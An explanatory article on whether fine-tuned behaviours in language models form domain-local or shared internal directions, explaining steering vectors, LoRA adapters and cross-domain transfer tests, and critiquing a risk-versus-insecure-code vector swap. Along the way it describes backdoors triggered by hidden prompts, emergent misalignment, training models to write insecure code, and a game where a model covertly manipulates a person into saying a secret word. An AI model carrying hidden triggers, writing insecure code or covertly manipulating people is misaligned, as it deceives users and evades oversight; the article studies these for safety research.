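# Are behaviours fine-tuned into language models stored separately for each domain or shared across tasks? The evidence from cross-domain transfer tests

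## What is a fine-tuned behavioural feature, and what would make it local or shared?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to give it a new skill, style or habit. The effects often extend beyond those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between lotteries in which the right answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of a large prize rather than a smaller sum for certain. The training data contained only choices, yet when the researchers asked a trained model to describe its predisposition towards lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this exchange. It is an example of behavioural self-awareness, a fine-tuned model's ability to describe a trained behaviour that its training data never described.

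Some change inside the model produces the choices, and perhaps the self-description too. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, would call this change a feature. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that produces the behaviour when researchers add it and weakens the behaviour when they remove it. We can't tell from the conversation alone how general the feature is. It might concern only lotteries, or it might concern risk of every sort, in which case the model might also recommend volatile shares and write careless code. Distinguishing these possibilities takes a small amount of linear algebra.

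### Activations, adapters and steering vectors

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each one. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the list has 12,288 entries. These numbers are the model's activations, and the running list that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, a change that one layer makes in some direction remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Much work in the field assumes that such directions carry meaning. *Why Steering Works* (2026) relies on this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an abstract concept such as caution corresponds roughly to a line, or a flat subspace, in the space of activations.

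Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's input into its output. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which many of the experiments on fine-tuned behaviours use. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small adapter beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

W is a d × k matrix, A is r × k, and B is d × r. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the adapter's contribution. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, a rank-1 adapter adjusts 24,576 numbers, compared with about 151 million for full fine-tuning.

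In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row and B is a single column, so Ax is a single number and the adapter always adds a multiple of B. The input changes only the size and sign of that multiple. This is enough for the lottery habit. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and all of its answers to held-out questions counted as self-aware. A rank-32 adapter on every layer did no better.

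A steering vector fixes the amount as well. The researcher leaves the weights alone and adds the same vector v, at a chosen strength m, while the model runs:

h′ = h + mv

One early method of steering took the difference between a model's residual-stream activations on two contrasting prompts (for instance, a reckless gambler and a careful saver) and added it at a chosen layer. Adding this steering vector is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to its output, so it is a very small weight change. Adapters also shift the activations, but unlike a steering vector's, their shift depends on the input.

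Replacing a fine-tuned adapter with a single vector introduces two errors, which *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives using a Taylor expansion. When the adapter's strength is raised from zero to s, the activations change by s times a derivative, plus a remainder. The derivative is a direction in activation space that varies somewhat between prompts, so Kunda and colleagues average it over a sample of activations to get one vector. The first error is the remainder, whose bound grows with the square of s and with the curvature of the model's response. The second comes from the averaging, which discards whatever in the derivative depended on the prompt. A single vector therefore describes a fine-tune well when the response is close to a straight line and points in nearly the same direction for every input.

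Narrow training may meet that second condition because, if every example favours risk, a constant push towards risk lowers the training error on every example, and nothing in the data penalises the same push on a recipe or a weather report. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such a push in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five tokens. An AI agent given these differences identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. The researchers also restored the original model's activations along the difference direction alone. All three models they tested then predicted the training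 data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the push were a form of overfitting.

In the same experiments, chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. The claim that a fine-tune is a direction is therefore about narrow fine-tunes. Most of the evidence on domains also comes from narrow fine-tunes, which are convenient to study, so it may not hold for other kinds.

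### When an adapter acts as a constant

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea most directly. In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model acts on a conclusion that its training data only implied, as in the lottery model's self-description. Wang and colleagues added other cases. In one, a model was trained on distances and compass bearings between "City 12345" and real cities, and then had to identify City 12345. In another, it was trained on inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless codename, and then had to describe the function. They used Gemma 3 12B throughout, with rank-64 adapters.

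A rank-1 adapter can only write along one line, whereas a rank-64 adapter could spread its output over 64 independent directions. If a rank-64 adapter still keeps to one line, that is a result of training. For each task, Wang and colleagues took the adapter on the best single layer (layer 22 for risk) and recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They then compared every pair of the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which runs from -1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. On the lottery, city and function tasks, the absolute values were almost always close to 1, which means the adapter almost always pushed along nearly the same line, even across the two unrelated texts.

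An absolute cosine near 1 shows that two vectors lie along the same line, but not that they have the same length or even point the same way. So the researchers replaced the adapter with a constant vector. They took its direction either from the first principal component of the recorded vectors (the single line that captures most of their variation) or from the average of those vectors after each was scaled to length one. These extracted vectors reproduced the generalisation imperfectly. On the function 3x + 2, they matched the adapter in early layers, but varied more between runs and generalised less well overall. Vectors trained from scratch, without an adapter, did better, equalling or beating the adapters on the lottery, city and function tasks.

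In the city and function tasks, the trained "constant" vector was added only at the codename's tokens, and in the lottery tasks only at the last token before the answer. The comparison also used single-layer adapters. When Wang and colleagues put adapters on all layers, the models learned the city and function training data but showed almost no out-of-context reasoning, so there was little generalisation to explain.

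Their explanation, which they call a fuzzy hypothesis, is that the original model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it for several purposes. Training finds a vector that activates the concept, and those circuits then produce the downstream behaviour, including the model's descriptions of itself. This idea has some support for risk, but looks less well founded for the other cases. The vocabulary items closest to the vector of a model trained to play safe included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The items closest to the vector for Tokyo were gibberish, and retraining the function vectors from different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

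The account in which one vector produces both a behaviour and the model's self-report of it has not been confirmed for conditional behaviours. Wang and colleagues studied a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a hidden trigger is in the prompt. They trained models to choose riskily with the trigger and safely without it, then asked the models whether they had a backdoor. Models trained with adapters and models trained with steering vectors both made nearly perfect choices on new examples, but were worse than the original model at reporting the backdoor. Since the adapter failed too, the result does not show that a vector lacks something an adapter has.

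A constant change inside a model can produce a behaviour confined to one context. In the part of the backdoor task that worked, the researchers added the same vector at the same position whether or not the trigger was present, but the resulting behaviour still depended on the trigger. Their preliminary evidence points to attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier ones. When they restored the original model's attention queries at the last token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. Plausibly, the vector makes the last token draw on the trigger's position, which pushes the model towards risk only when the trigger is there.

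### Local or shared, at two levels

A domain is the subject matter of the training examples, such as lotteries, medical advice or code. A task is what the model has to do with that subject matter, such as choosing, advising or describing itself. The lottery model's description of itself as risk-seeking is an example of transfer between tasks within one domain. A single vector that serves both choosing and self-description doesn't show whether the training also affects code.

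A domain-localised feature produces a behaviour in the domain where the model learned it and has no more effect than a control intervention in other domains. The definition needs this comparison because any large enough intervention will disturb a model somehow. A shared feature produces related behaviour in several domains, including ones absent from training.

Both definitions depend on where one draws the borders between domains. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on unobjectionable examples of sex-based selection in settings such as livestock breeding. The share of misaligned answers rose from 3.4% to 51.1% on questions about gender equality among people, but reached only 1.8% on a standard test of general misalignment. The behaviour spread to a second domain if animals and people count as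 separate domains, but not if all sex-based selection counts as one.

Even once the boundaries between domains are settled, asking whether a feature is local or shared combines two questions. The behavioural question is whether a model trained in one domain acts differently in others. The second question, about representation, is whether the resulting directions coincide when researchers train separate models on two domains. Neither answer can be inferred from the other.

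Emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset, is an example of the first failure. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from fine-tunes of one model, Olmo-3.1-32B. The average cosine was 0.77 between directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but -0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code, even though insecure code also produces misbehaviour well outside programming. One possible reason is that different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest case, where two vectors differ only by a component that has no effect on later layers. Similar directions also need careful interpretation, because fine-tunes that start from the same released model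 are not fully independent evidence (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found the opposite pattern in backdoors. Backdoors with different triggers and effects used overlapping internal features, even though each behaviour appeared only with its own trigger. Bozoukov and colleagues report a case where the answer to both questions is no. The directions for self-description about lotteries and about insecure code were close to perpendicular, and each had little effect in the other domain.

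| | Internal directions coincide | Internal directions do not coincide |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour spreads** | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice: cosine 0.77 (Li and colleagues) | Bad medical advice and insecure code: cosine -0.04 (Li and colleagues) |
| **Behaviour stays confined** | Backdoors with different triggers: overlapping features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Self-description about lotteries and about insecure code: cosines near zero (Bozoukov and colleagues) |

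The backdoor cell has the weakest evidence of the four. A trigger is not a domain in the ordinary sense, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into many candidate features) rather than one direction per fine-tune. But Wang and colleagues found a constant vector with a conditional effect, which makes the combination easy to believe.

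Much of the interest in this question comes from the persona selection model, a popular explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread. Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed it in 2026, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Fine-tuning data then act as evidence about who the Assistant is, and the model shifts towards the character that best explains them. On this view, the lottery model has taken on the character of a risk-taker, which should be recognisable in other domains too, so the feature should be shared. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits from early in pretraining still steer the finished model, so such characters may well be available to select. However, Bozoukov and colleagues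 take their localised features as a hint of separate "self-aware personas" for separate contexts, and Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. If narrow fine-tuning mostly produces local features, the persona account needs a new character for every domain, which makes it hard to say what the account predicts.

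## How does a cross-domain transfer test work?

To find out whether a feature is local or shared, researchers learn one vector in each of two domains and test how well each can replace the other. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model prefer risky bets in lotteries (domain A) and recommend risky treatments in medical advice (domain B). The vectors learned in these domains are vA and vB. Researchers can measure the angle between them, remove what they have in common (in two different ways), and apply vA in domain B. Bozoukov and colleagues used most of this procedure to argue that self-description is local to its domain.

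### Getting two comparable vectors

Both vectors have to come from the same original model, since directions inside one model have no fixed relation to directions inside another. They also have to come from the same layer. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to build risk-taking vectors in four open models, and compared each vector with its counterparts at other layers. The absolute cosine was typically about 0.5 for vectors two layers apart, and close to the value for random vectors when they were eight layers apart. A researcher who compared a lottery vector from layer 12 with a medical vector from layer 20 might therefore find no similarity even if the model used one feature for both.

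The researcher next confirms that each vector works in the domain where it was learned. If vA doesn't produce risky bets, its failure to produce risky medical advice is not evidence that the behaviour is stored separately for each domain. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a simple task such as giving the opposite of a word. Nadaf excluded from the causal analysis any task whose vectors averaged 10% accuracy or less in the domain where they were learned.

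Sometimes, though, a vector fails in the domain it was learned on but works in another. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions and used vectors to make models mention the hints in their reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors learned on two of the three question sets had almost no effect on their own set but worked on the third. A vector that fails in its own domain therefore can't support a claim of localisation, but it may still contain a feature that is useful elsewhere.

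### The four tests

In the formulas below, v̂ is the vector v rescaled to length one, and the dot is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The simplest test is the cosine similarity:

cos(vA, vB) = v̂A · v̂B

Computing the cosine requires no text generation, so a researcher can compare thousands of pairs with little compute, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone scores the behaviour. But the cosine gives every direction equal weight, which later layers may not do.

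Evidence on whether the cosine predicts transfer is mixed. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) compares vectors distilled from models trained by reinforcement learning on different topics, and reports that pairs with higher cosines transferred better. Nadaf compared 4,032 pairs of prompt templates across 12 tasks and six models, and found that the cosine explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer after accounting for the task. These results may be compatible, because Nadaf changed only the wording of the prompt within each task, and most vectors that worked at all transferred well across those wordings.

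Another test removes B's direction from A's vector before adding it to the model:

vA′ = vA − (vA · v̂B) v̂B

The researcher adds vA′ in domain A and calculates retention, the effect of vA′ divided by the effect of vA. If retention is low, the part that the two vectors share produced much of vA's effect in domain A, which can't be determined from the cosine alone. If the cosine is small, removing the shared part changes vA very little. At a cosine of 0.1, vA′ keeps 99.5% of the original length, so high retention is expected and adds little evidence.

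When Kocielnik and colleagues removed certain directions from vectors built from task instructions, the vectors became only about 5% shorter but lost 59% of their effect on behaviour. A 5% loss of length corresponds to removing a component about 0.31 times as long as the original vector.

The removal can also take place in the model itself. The researcher adds the unedited vA, and at every layer and token subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along B's direction:

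h ← h − (h · v̂B) v̂B

Because directions change with depth, v̂B here has to be B's direction at the layer being edited. At the layer where vA is added, removing B's direction from the activations has the same effect on vA as removing it from the vector beforehand. The two methods differ in later layers, which can turn a push along vA into activity along B's direction even when vA is perpendicular to it. Only removal from the activations blocks this. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the methods on vectors derived from a model's own choices in betting games. Removing the directions of the task-instruction vectors from these vectors left 92% of the effect on behaviour, while removing the same directions from the activations left 40%.

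A loss of this kind has more than one explanation, since the activations contain much besides what the researcher added. In a check on questionnaire answers, Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the activations twelve directions for surface properties, such as large quantities and rating formats. Steering stopped working, with a median retention of -0.11, compared with 0.99 when they removed twelve random directions. But removing the surface directions also shifted the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted how the models produce answers. In that case, the result doesn't show that the vectors share any content about risk.

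The remaining test applies vA in domain B and measures behaviour B:

h′ = h + m vA

This test is the only one of the four that directly checks whether a feature is domain-localised, but it doesn't show why a vector has an effect in another domain. A lottery vector could increase risky medical advice because the model has a single risk feature, or because two separate features influence the same later computation. The result can also depend on the direction of transfer, since vA may work in B even when vB does not work in A, whereas their cosine similarity is the same both ways.

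### Normalised transfer

The raw rate of behaviour B under vA is hard to interpret alone. If 30% of the steered model's medical answers are risky, that might be a large effect or none. Normalised transfer compares it with two other rates:

T(A→B) = (cross-applied rate − unsteered rate) / (home rate − unsteered rate)

The cross-applied rate is how often behaviour B occurs with vA, the home rate is how often it occurs with vB, and the unsteered rate is how often it occurs with no vector. Suppose behaviour B is giving risky answers, the cross-applied rate is 30% and the home rate is 80%. If the unsteered rate is also 30%, transfer is zero. If the unsteered rate is 5%, transfer is (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 33%.

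Dividing by the effect of B's own vector matters because some domains are much easier to steer than others. Using each question set's own vector, Nguyen and colleagues increased the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that mentioned one type of hint by 26 percentage points on one set but by only 6 on another. The size of the effect depended mainly on which set they applied a vector to, and much less on which set they had learned it from. Without the division, a vector learned elsewhere that gains 6 points on the harder set would look weak, even though it works as well as that set's own vector.

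Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used a forerunner of this measure in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets covering traits such as sycophancy and attitudes to AI risk. They applied each vector at several strengths, fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer at each strength, and used the slope to measure steerability. Their "relative steerability" is the slope for a vector from one setting divided by the slope for the target setting's own vector. A slope already measures change, so there is no need to subtract the unsteered rate.

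That study changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, so it did not test different domains in the sense used here. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly worked well under the altered ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Despite these averages, steering moved almost half of the individual answers in the wrong direction on several datasets. Part of the variation between answers depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B.

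Later studies have explained some of the unreliability. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the activation differences between individual training examples and their opposites point in similar directions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. If so, a vector may sometimes transfer poorly because it is crude, even when the underlying feature is shared. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) extends the comparison to a larger change, using a similar ratio, called recovery, for vectors moved between images and text. It compares performance over the whole range of strengths that each setting tolerates,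 so the result depends less on one choice of strength.

Kocielnik and colleagues found very little transfer between two games that both involve pursuing a reward at increasing risk. A vector from models' choices in a card game shifted the same models' choices in a balloon-inflating game by 0.12 on a log-odds scale, about 7% of the 1.63 shift from the balloon game's own vector.

Ratios like these become meaningless when the home effect is close to zero. Some retention figures in Kocielnik and colleagues' data were as extreme as -8.85 and -12.54 for this reason, and an unweighted average that included them had the opposite sign from the weighted one. Tan and colleagues excluded settings where the target's own vector had a steerability below 0.25. It is safest to report the three rates alongside the ratio, so readers can see how much effect there was to transfer.

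### A worked example with three axes

A small example shows why no single test is enough. Let s, a and b be perpendicular axes of length one in the model's activation space, and let the two vectors be

vA = 0.6s + 0.8a

vB = 0.6s + 0.8b

Each vector has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. They overlap only on s, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Suppose the strength of a behaviour is zero without steering and proportional to how far a vector pushes along the axes the behaviour depends on. If behaviour B depends on s alone, vA and vB both push by 0.6, and transfer is 100%. If it depends on s + b, vA pushes by 0.6 and vB by 1.4, so transfer is 43%. If it depends on b alone, vA has no effect, so transfer is 0%.

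The last column of the table gives the retention for A's vector in its own domain after B's direction is removed, assuming behaviour A depends on the corresponding axes (s, s + a, or a).

| What each behaviour depends on | Effect of vA on B | Effect of vB on B | Normalised transfer | Retention of vA at home after removing vB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The common axis s alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 64% |
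| s plus the domain's own axis | 0.6 | 1.4 | 43% | 85% |
| The domain's own axis alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |

The cosine is 0.36 in every row, so it can't tell us which row describes the model. Retention does vary, but it is easy to misread. Removing vB from vA gives

vA′ = vA − 0.36vB = 0.384s + 0.8a − 0.288b

Over half of the push along s remains after the edit, because vB is only partly made of s. The edit also adds a push along −b that vA didn't have. In the first row, A's vector keeps 64% of its effect even though the two behaviours depend on exactly the same thing, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 64% that they are mostly separate.

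Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. If behaviour A depends on s alone and behaviour B on s + b, transfer is 43% from A to B but 100% from B to A. Reporting only one direction could make the feature look more local or more shared than it is.

In a model with a single layer and a linear response, removing B's direction from the activations would give the same retention figures as editing the vector. In real models, the two methods can give different results because of later layers. Suppose vA and vB are perpendicular, but a later layer responds to each by writing along a common axis that produces both behaviours. The cosine is zero and editing the vector has no effect, yet transfer could be complete. Removing B's direction from the activations would reveal the common axis, provided the researcher used B's direction as it appears at that later layer.

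### Controls

The unsteered baseline should use the same prompts as the steered runs, so researchers can compare answers one by one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the share of answers that gained the behaviour under steering minus the share that lost it. Counting only the gains would be misleading, because a vector that merely disrupts the model produces both gains and losses. They saw several cases in which large gains came with similarly large losses.

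A second control is to add random vectors of the same length. Their average effect is usually close to zero, so the tested vector's effect should be compared with their spread. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions per model and counted an effect only if it exceeded the random average by more than 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction. They repeated the random runs at each strength, which mattered because random vectors moved questionnaire answers five to nine times as far at eight times the standard strength. For the two removal tests, the equivalent control is to remove the same number of random directions.

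Comparisons also need a matched layer and dose, and vectors of equal length don't always give an equal dose. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the same length can be a small change in one direction and push activations far outside their normal range in another. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore scaled each vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Testing several strengths also helps, because rates can hit a ceiling. If the home vector already produces risky advice in every answer, a much weaker vector might do the same and score 100% transfer.

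Researchers check coherence to avoid counting broken output as behaviour. If B were secure coding, a vector that made the model write nonsense might seem to have made its code insecure. Nguyen and colleagues checked for looping, repetitive or incoherent reasoning, and found that steering increased it by two to three percentage points on average. Kocielnik and colleagues read their results from the model's next-token probabilities, so they recorded how much of the probability went to valid answers. It was 98% in the card game but only 4% in the balloon game, so the balloon-game scores describe the relative odds of answers that the model would rarely give in that form.

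The most easily overlooked control is a second vector for the same behaviour in the same domain. Without it, we don't know how similar two vectors should be when they produce the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues learned vectors for the same behaviours from the same samples, using seven types of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, but their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise doesn't explain this range, because repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples gave cosines above 0.99 within each prompt type. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two methods of imitating authors' styles reached comparable accuracy with average cosines between -0.03 and -0.05. If two lottery vectors can differ this much, a low cosine between a lottery vector and a medical one is weak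 evidence that the domains are separate.

The same comparison helps in interpreting removal tests. If removing one lottery vector from another leaves 95% of the effect, then 95% retention after removing a medical vector is not evidence of independence. Removing one direction at a time can also miss an effect's dependence on several. Kocielnik and colleagues tested vectors that were built from descriptions of risk-taking people and changed how models answered questionnaires. These vectors kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed the other families of vectors that changed questionnaire answers one family at a time, but only 7% when they removed all those families together.

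## What happened when vectors for risky choices and insecure code were swapped?

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether self-description is specific to each domain. They fine-tuned one copy of a coding model to prefer risky bets and another to write insecure code, then checked whether a vector from one domain could make the model claim the trait from the other. It rarely did, and they concluded that each domain has its own representation of self-awareness. The low rates rule out some possibilities, but the experiment has no unsteered baseline, and a model that has knowledge of itself can still fail the questions.

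### Three settings

All three settings come from *Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. The risk setting teaches a model to prefer risky lotteries, though the stakes need not be money. In *Interim Research Report*, a LessWrong post that reproduces this setting on Gemma 3 12B, one of the 288 training and validation questions offers a choice between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. In the code setting, a model learns to write programs with memory leaks and other vulnerabilities.

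In the remaining setting, a game called Make Me Say, the model learns to get a person to say a secret word ("ring" in one version, "spring" in another) without using the word or letting the person work out what it is. Bozoukov and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B for risk, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for code and Gemma-2-27B for the game.

After the training, the researchers asked each model about itself and measured the share of answers that attributed the trained behaviour to the model, which they call self-aware answers. The risk questions cover whether the model prefers risk or safety, how it thinks its developers trained it to choose between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it is from 0 to 100. One code question is "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and another asks for a security rating from 0 to 100. The game questions require the model to reveal the word, for instance by defining it, naming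 a film with the word in its title, or picking it from a list of ten. The researchers don't explain which numerical ratings counted as self-aware or how many answers each rate is based on.

### Three vectors for each domain

They obtained vectors in three ways. One is the column B of a rank-1 adapter. Another, following Wang and colleagues, is the first principal component of the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The remaining method, direct optimisation, needs no adapter. It starts with a vector h, adds it to the model's activations, and adjusts it to minimise

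L(h) = −log P(Y₊ | X; h)

X is a training prompt and Y₊ is the desired completion, such as the risky option or a piece of insecure code. The loss is small when the steered model assigns that completion a high probability. This training doesn't include any self-descriptions either.

| Share of answers counted as self-aware | Risk | Code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
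| Higher-rank adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly optimised vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector did about as well as a full set of adapters on the code questions but somewhat worse in the game, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity. Every method reached 1.00 on risk, so the risk results can't be used to tell which vector works best.

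### The swap

Since vectors from different models aren't comparable, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the risk data. This gave them three risk vectors and three code vectors for the same model, and nine cosine similarities between risk and code vectors.

| | Code: LoRA B | Code: principal component | Code: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk: LoRA B** | 0.02 | -0.27 | 0.06 |
| **Risk: principal component** | -0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
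| **Risk: optimised** | 0.11 | -0.09 | -0.01 |

Pairs of vectors made by the same method are almost exactly perpendicular. The signs of the adapter and principal-component vectors matter little, because flipping the signs of both A and B leaves an adapter unchanged, and a principal component has no preferred sign. Ignoring sign, the largest overlap is 0.27, between the risk adapter's B and the code principal component.

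Removing the code directions left the risk vectors with rates of 0.92 to 1.00, and seven of the nine combinations scored 1.00. Removing the risk directions left the code vectors with rates of 0.82 to 0.87. This high retention adds little evidence, because even a vector whose cosine with the removed direction is 0.27 keeps 96% of its length after editing. It is also unclear which kind of removal the researchers used for code. In the main text they describe editing the vectors, but in the appendix they describe removing the directions from the residual stream, which is a stricter test.

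The principal-component vector for code scored 0.76 before any removal and at least 0.82 afterwards. Removing part of a vector shouldn't normally improve it, so the gain may come from noise or a change in steering strength. The printed rates also depend on which risk vector the researchers removed, and hardly at all on which code vector they used for steering. That would make more sense if the table's row and column labels were reversed.

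The cross-application test is stronger evidence than cosine similarity, because perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that five trait vectors had overlapping effects on behaviour, although no pairwise cosine was above 0.086. Bozoukov and colleagues found little sign of such overlap between their risk and code vectors. With the three risk vectors, Qwen described its code as insecure in 22%, 18% and 22% of its answers. With the three code vectors, it described itself as risk-seeking in 11%, 11% and 10%.

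### The missing baseline

Bozoukov and colleagues call this minimal transfer. Judging that requires knowing how often the unsteered model calls its code insecure or itself risk-seeking, and they report neither rate. The table below therefore gives normalised transfer under several assumed baselines, using the directly optimised vectors. These scored 0.22 on code, against a home rate of 0.87, and 0.10 on risk, against a home rate of 1.00. The home rate for risk comes from Gemma-2-9B because the researchers give none for unedited risk vectors on Qwen. It is probably about right, since most of the edited risk vectors scored 1.00 on Qwen.

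| Assumed unsteered rate | Risk vector on code questions | Code vector on risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 16% | 0% |
| 20% | 3% | -13% |
| 30% | -14% | -29% |
| 50% | -76% | -80% |

The same rates could mean that a quarter of the effect transfers, that none does, or that the vector pushes the model's answers in the opposite direction, depending on the baseline. The baseline could even be 50%, since a model that answered at random would reach that rate on a question with two possible answers.

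A low baseline seems more likely, because models tend to rate their own behaviour too favourably. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict rates of behaviour for themselves and for capable AI agents in general. For harmful behaviours, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 0.15 lower than those they predicted for agents in general. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), unmodified GPT-4.1 models rated their own misalignment at an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

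That figure is a different model's average score on broader questions, so it is only a rough guide. If Qwen's unsteered rate were also 4%, transfer would be 22% from risk to code and 6% from code to risk. The 22% would be weak but nonzero transfer, and we would need to compare it with the effect of a random vector of the same strength to know whether it was specific to the risk vector.

Baselines can also be high. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained adapters that make fine-tuned models describe their own behaviour, and also questioned each model without its adapter. One model had been fine-tuned only to give thorough answers. Its answers described this trait on 72% of prompts with the adapter and 55% without it.

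The sample size is also unknown. If each rate came from 100 independent answers, a measured rate of 0.22 would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.14 and 0.31. The difference between 25% transfer and none could then be partly due to chance.

### Which layers and which adapters?

Bozoukov and colleagues don't state whether the two domains' vectors come from the same layer of Qwen. Their best single layer for code was layer 6 of 64. The only layer they name for risk is layer 19 of a different model, Gemma-2-9B. If the risk vectors on Qwen came from a later layer than the code vectors, low cosine similarities would be unsurprising even if the domains shared a feature, because similarity falls quickly with depth.

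An early layer such as layer 6 may be a poor place to compare vectors. When Nguyen and colleagues compared their vectors for making models acknowledge hints, all those that didn't align with the rest came from layers 1 to 7. One vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the vectors from other question sets, yet it still worked on one of those sets. The perpendicular code vectors might also work across domains without aligning, although their low cross-application rates suggest otherwise.

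The principal components probably come from different layers or adapters than the B vectors, perhaps from the higher-rank adapters. A rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of B, and nothing in Qwen's architecture changes the direction of its output before that output joins the residual stream. At the adapter's own layer, the activation differences should therefore all lie along B, and their first principal component should be B itself, apart from sign and length. The cosine between the risk B and the code principal component would then be 0.02 or -0.02, matching the cosine between the two Bs, but the published value is -0.27. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the near-zero cosines between vectors of the same type, but it makes it harder to know what those cosines compare.

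The researchers had three vectors per domain but did not report how similar two risk vectors are to each other. In *Interim Research Report*, two vectors for playing safe at one layer of Gemma 3 12B had a cosine of about 0.5. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the directions from a probe and from rank-1 adapters had average absolute cosines of only 0.01 to 0.03 on an instruction-following task. Yet the methods compared in that paper steered models similarly on most tasks.

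### Separate traits or separate self-awareness?

A more basic problem is how the researchers scored the code questions. They counted an answer as self-aware if the model said its code was insecure, which is reasonable for a model that has learned to write insecure code. But a model with the risk vector may still write secure code. If it does, "secure" is the accurate answer, yet the researchers would count it as a lack of self-awareness.

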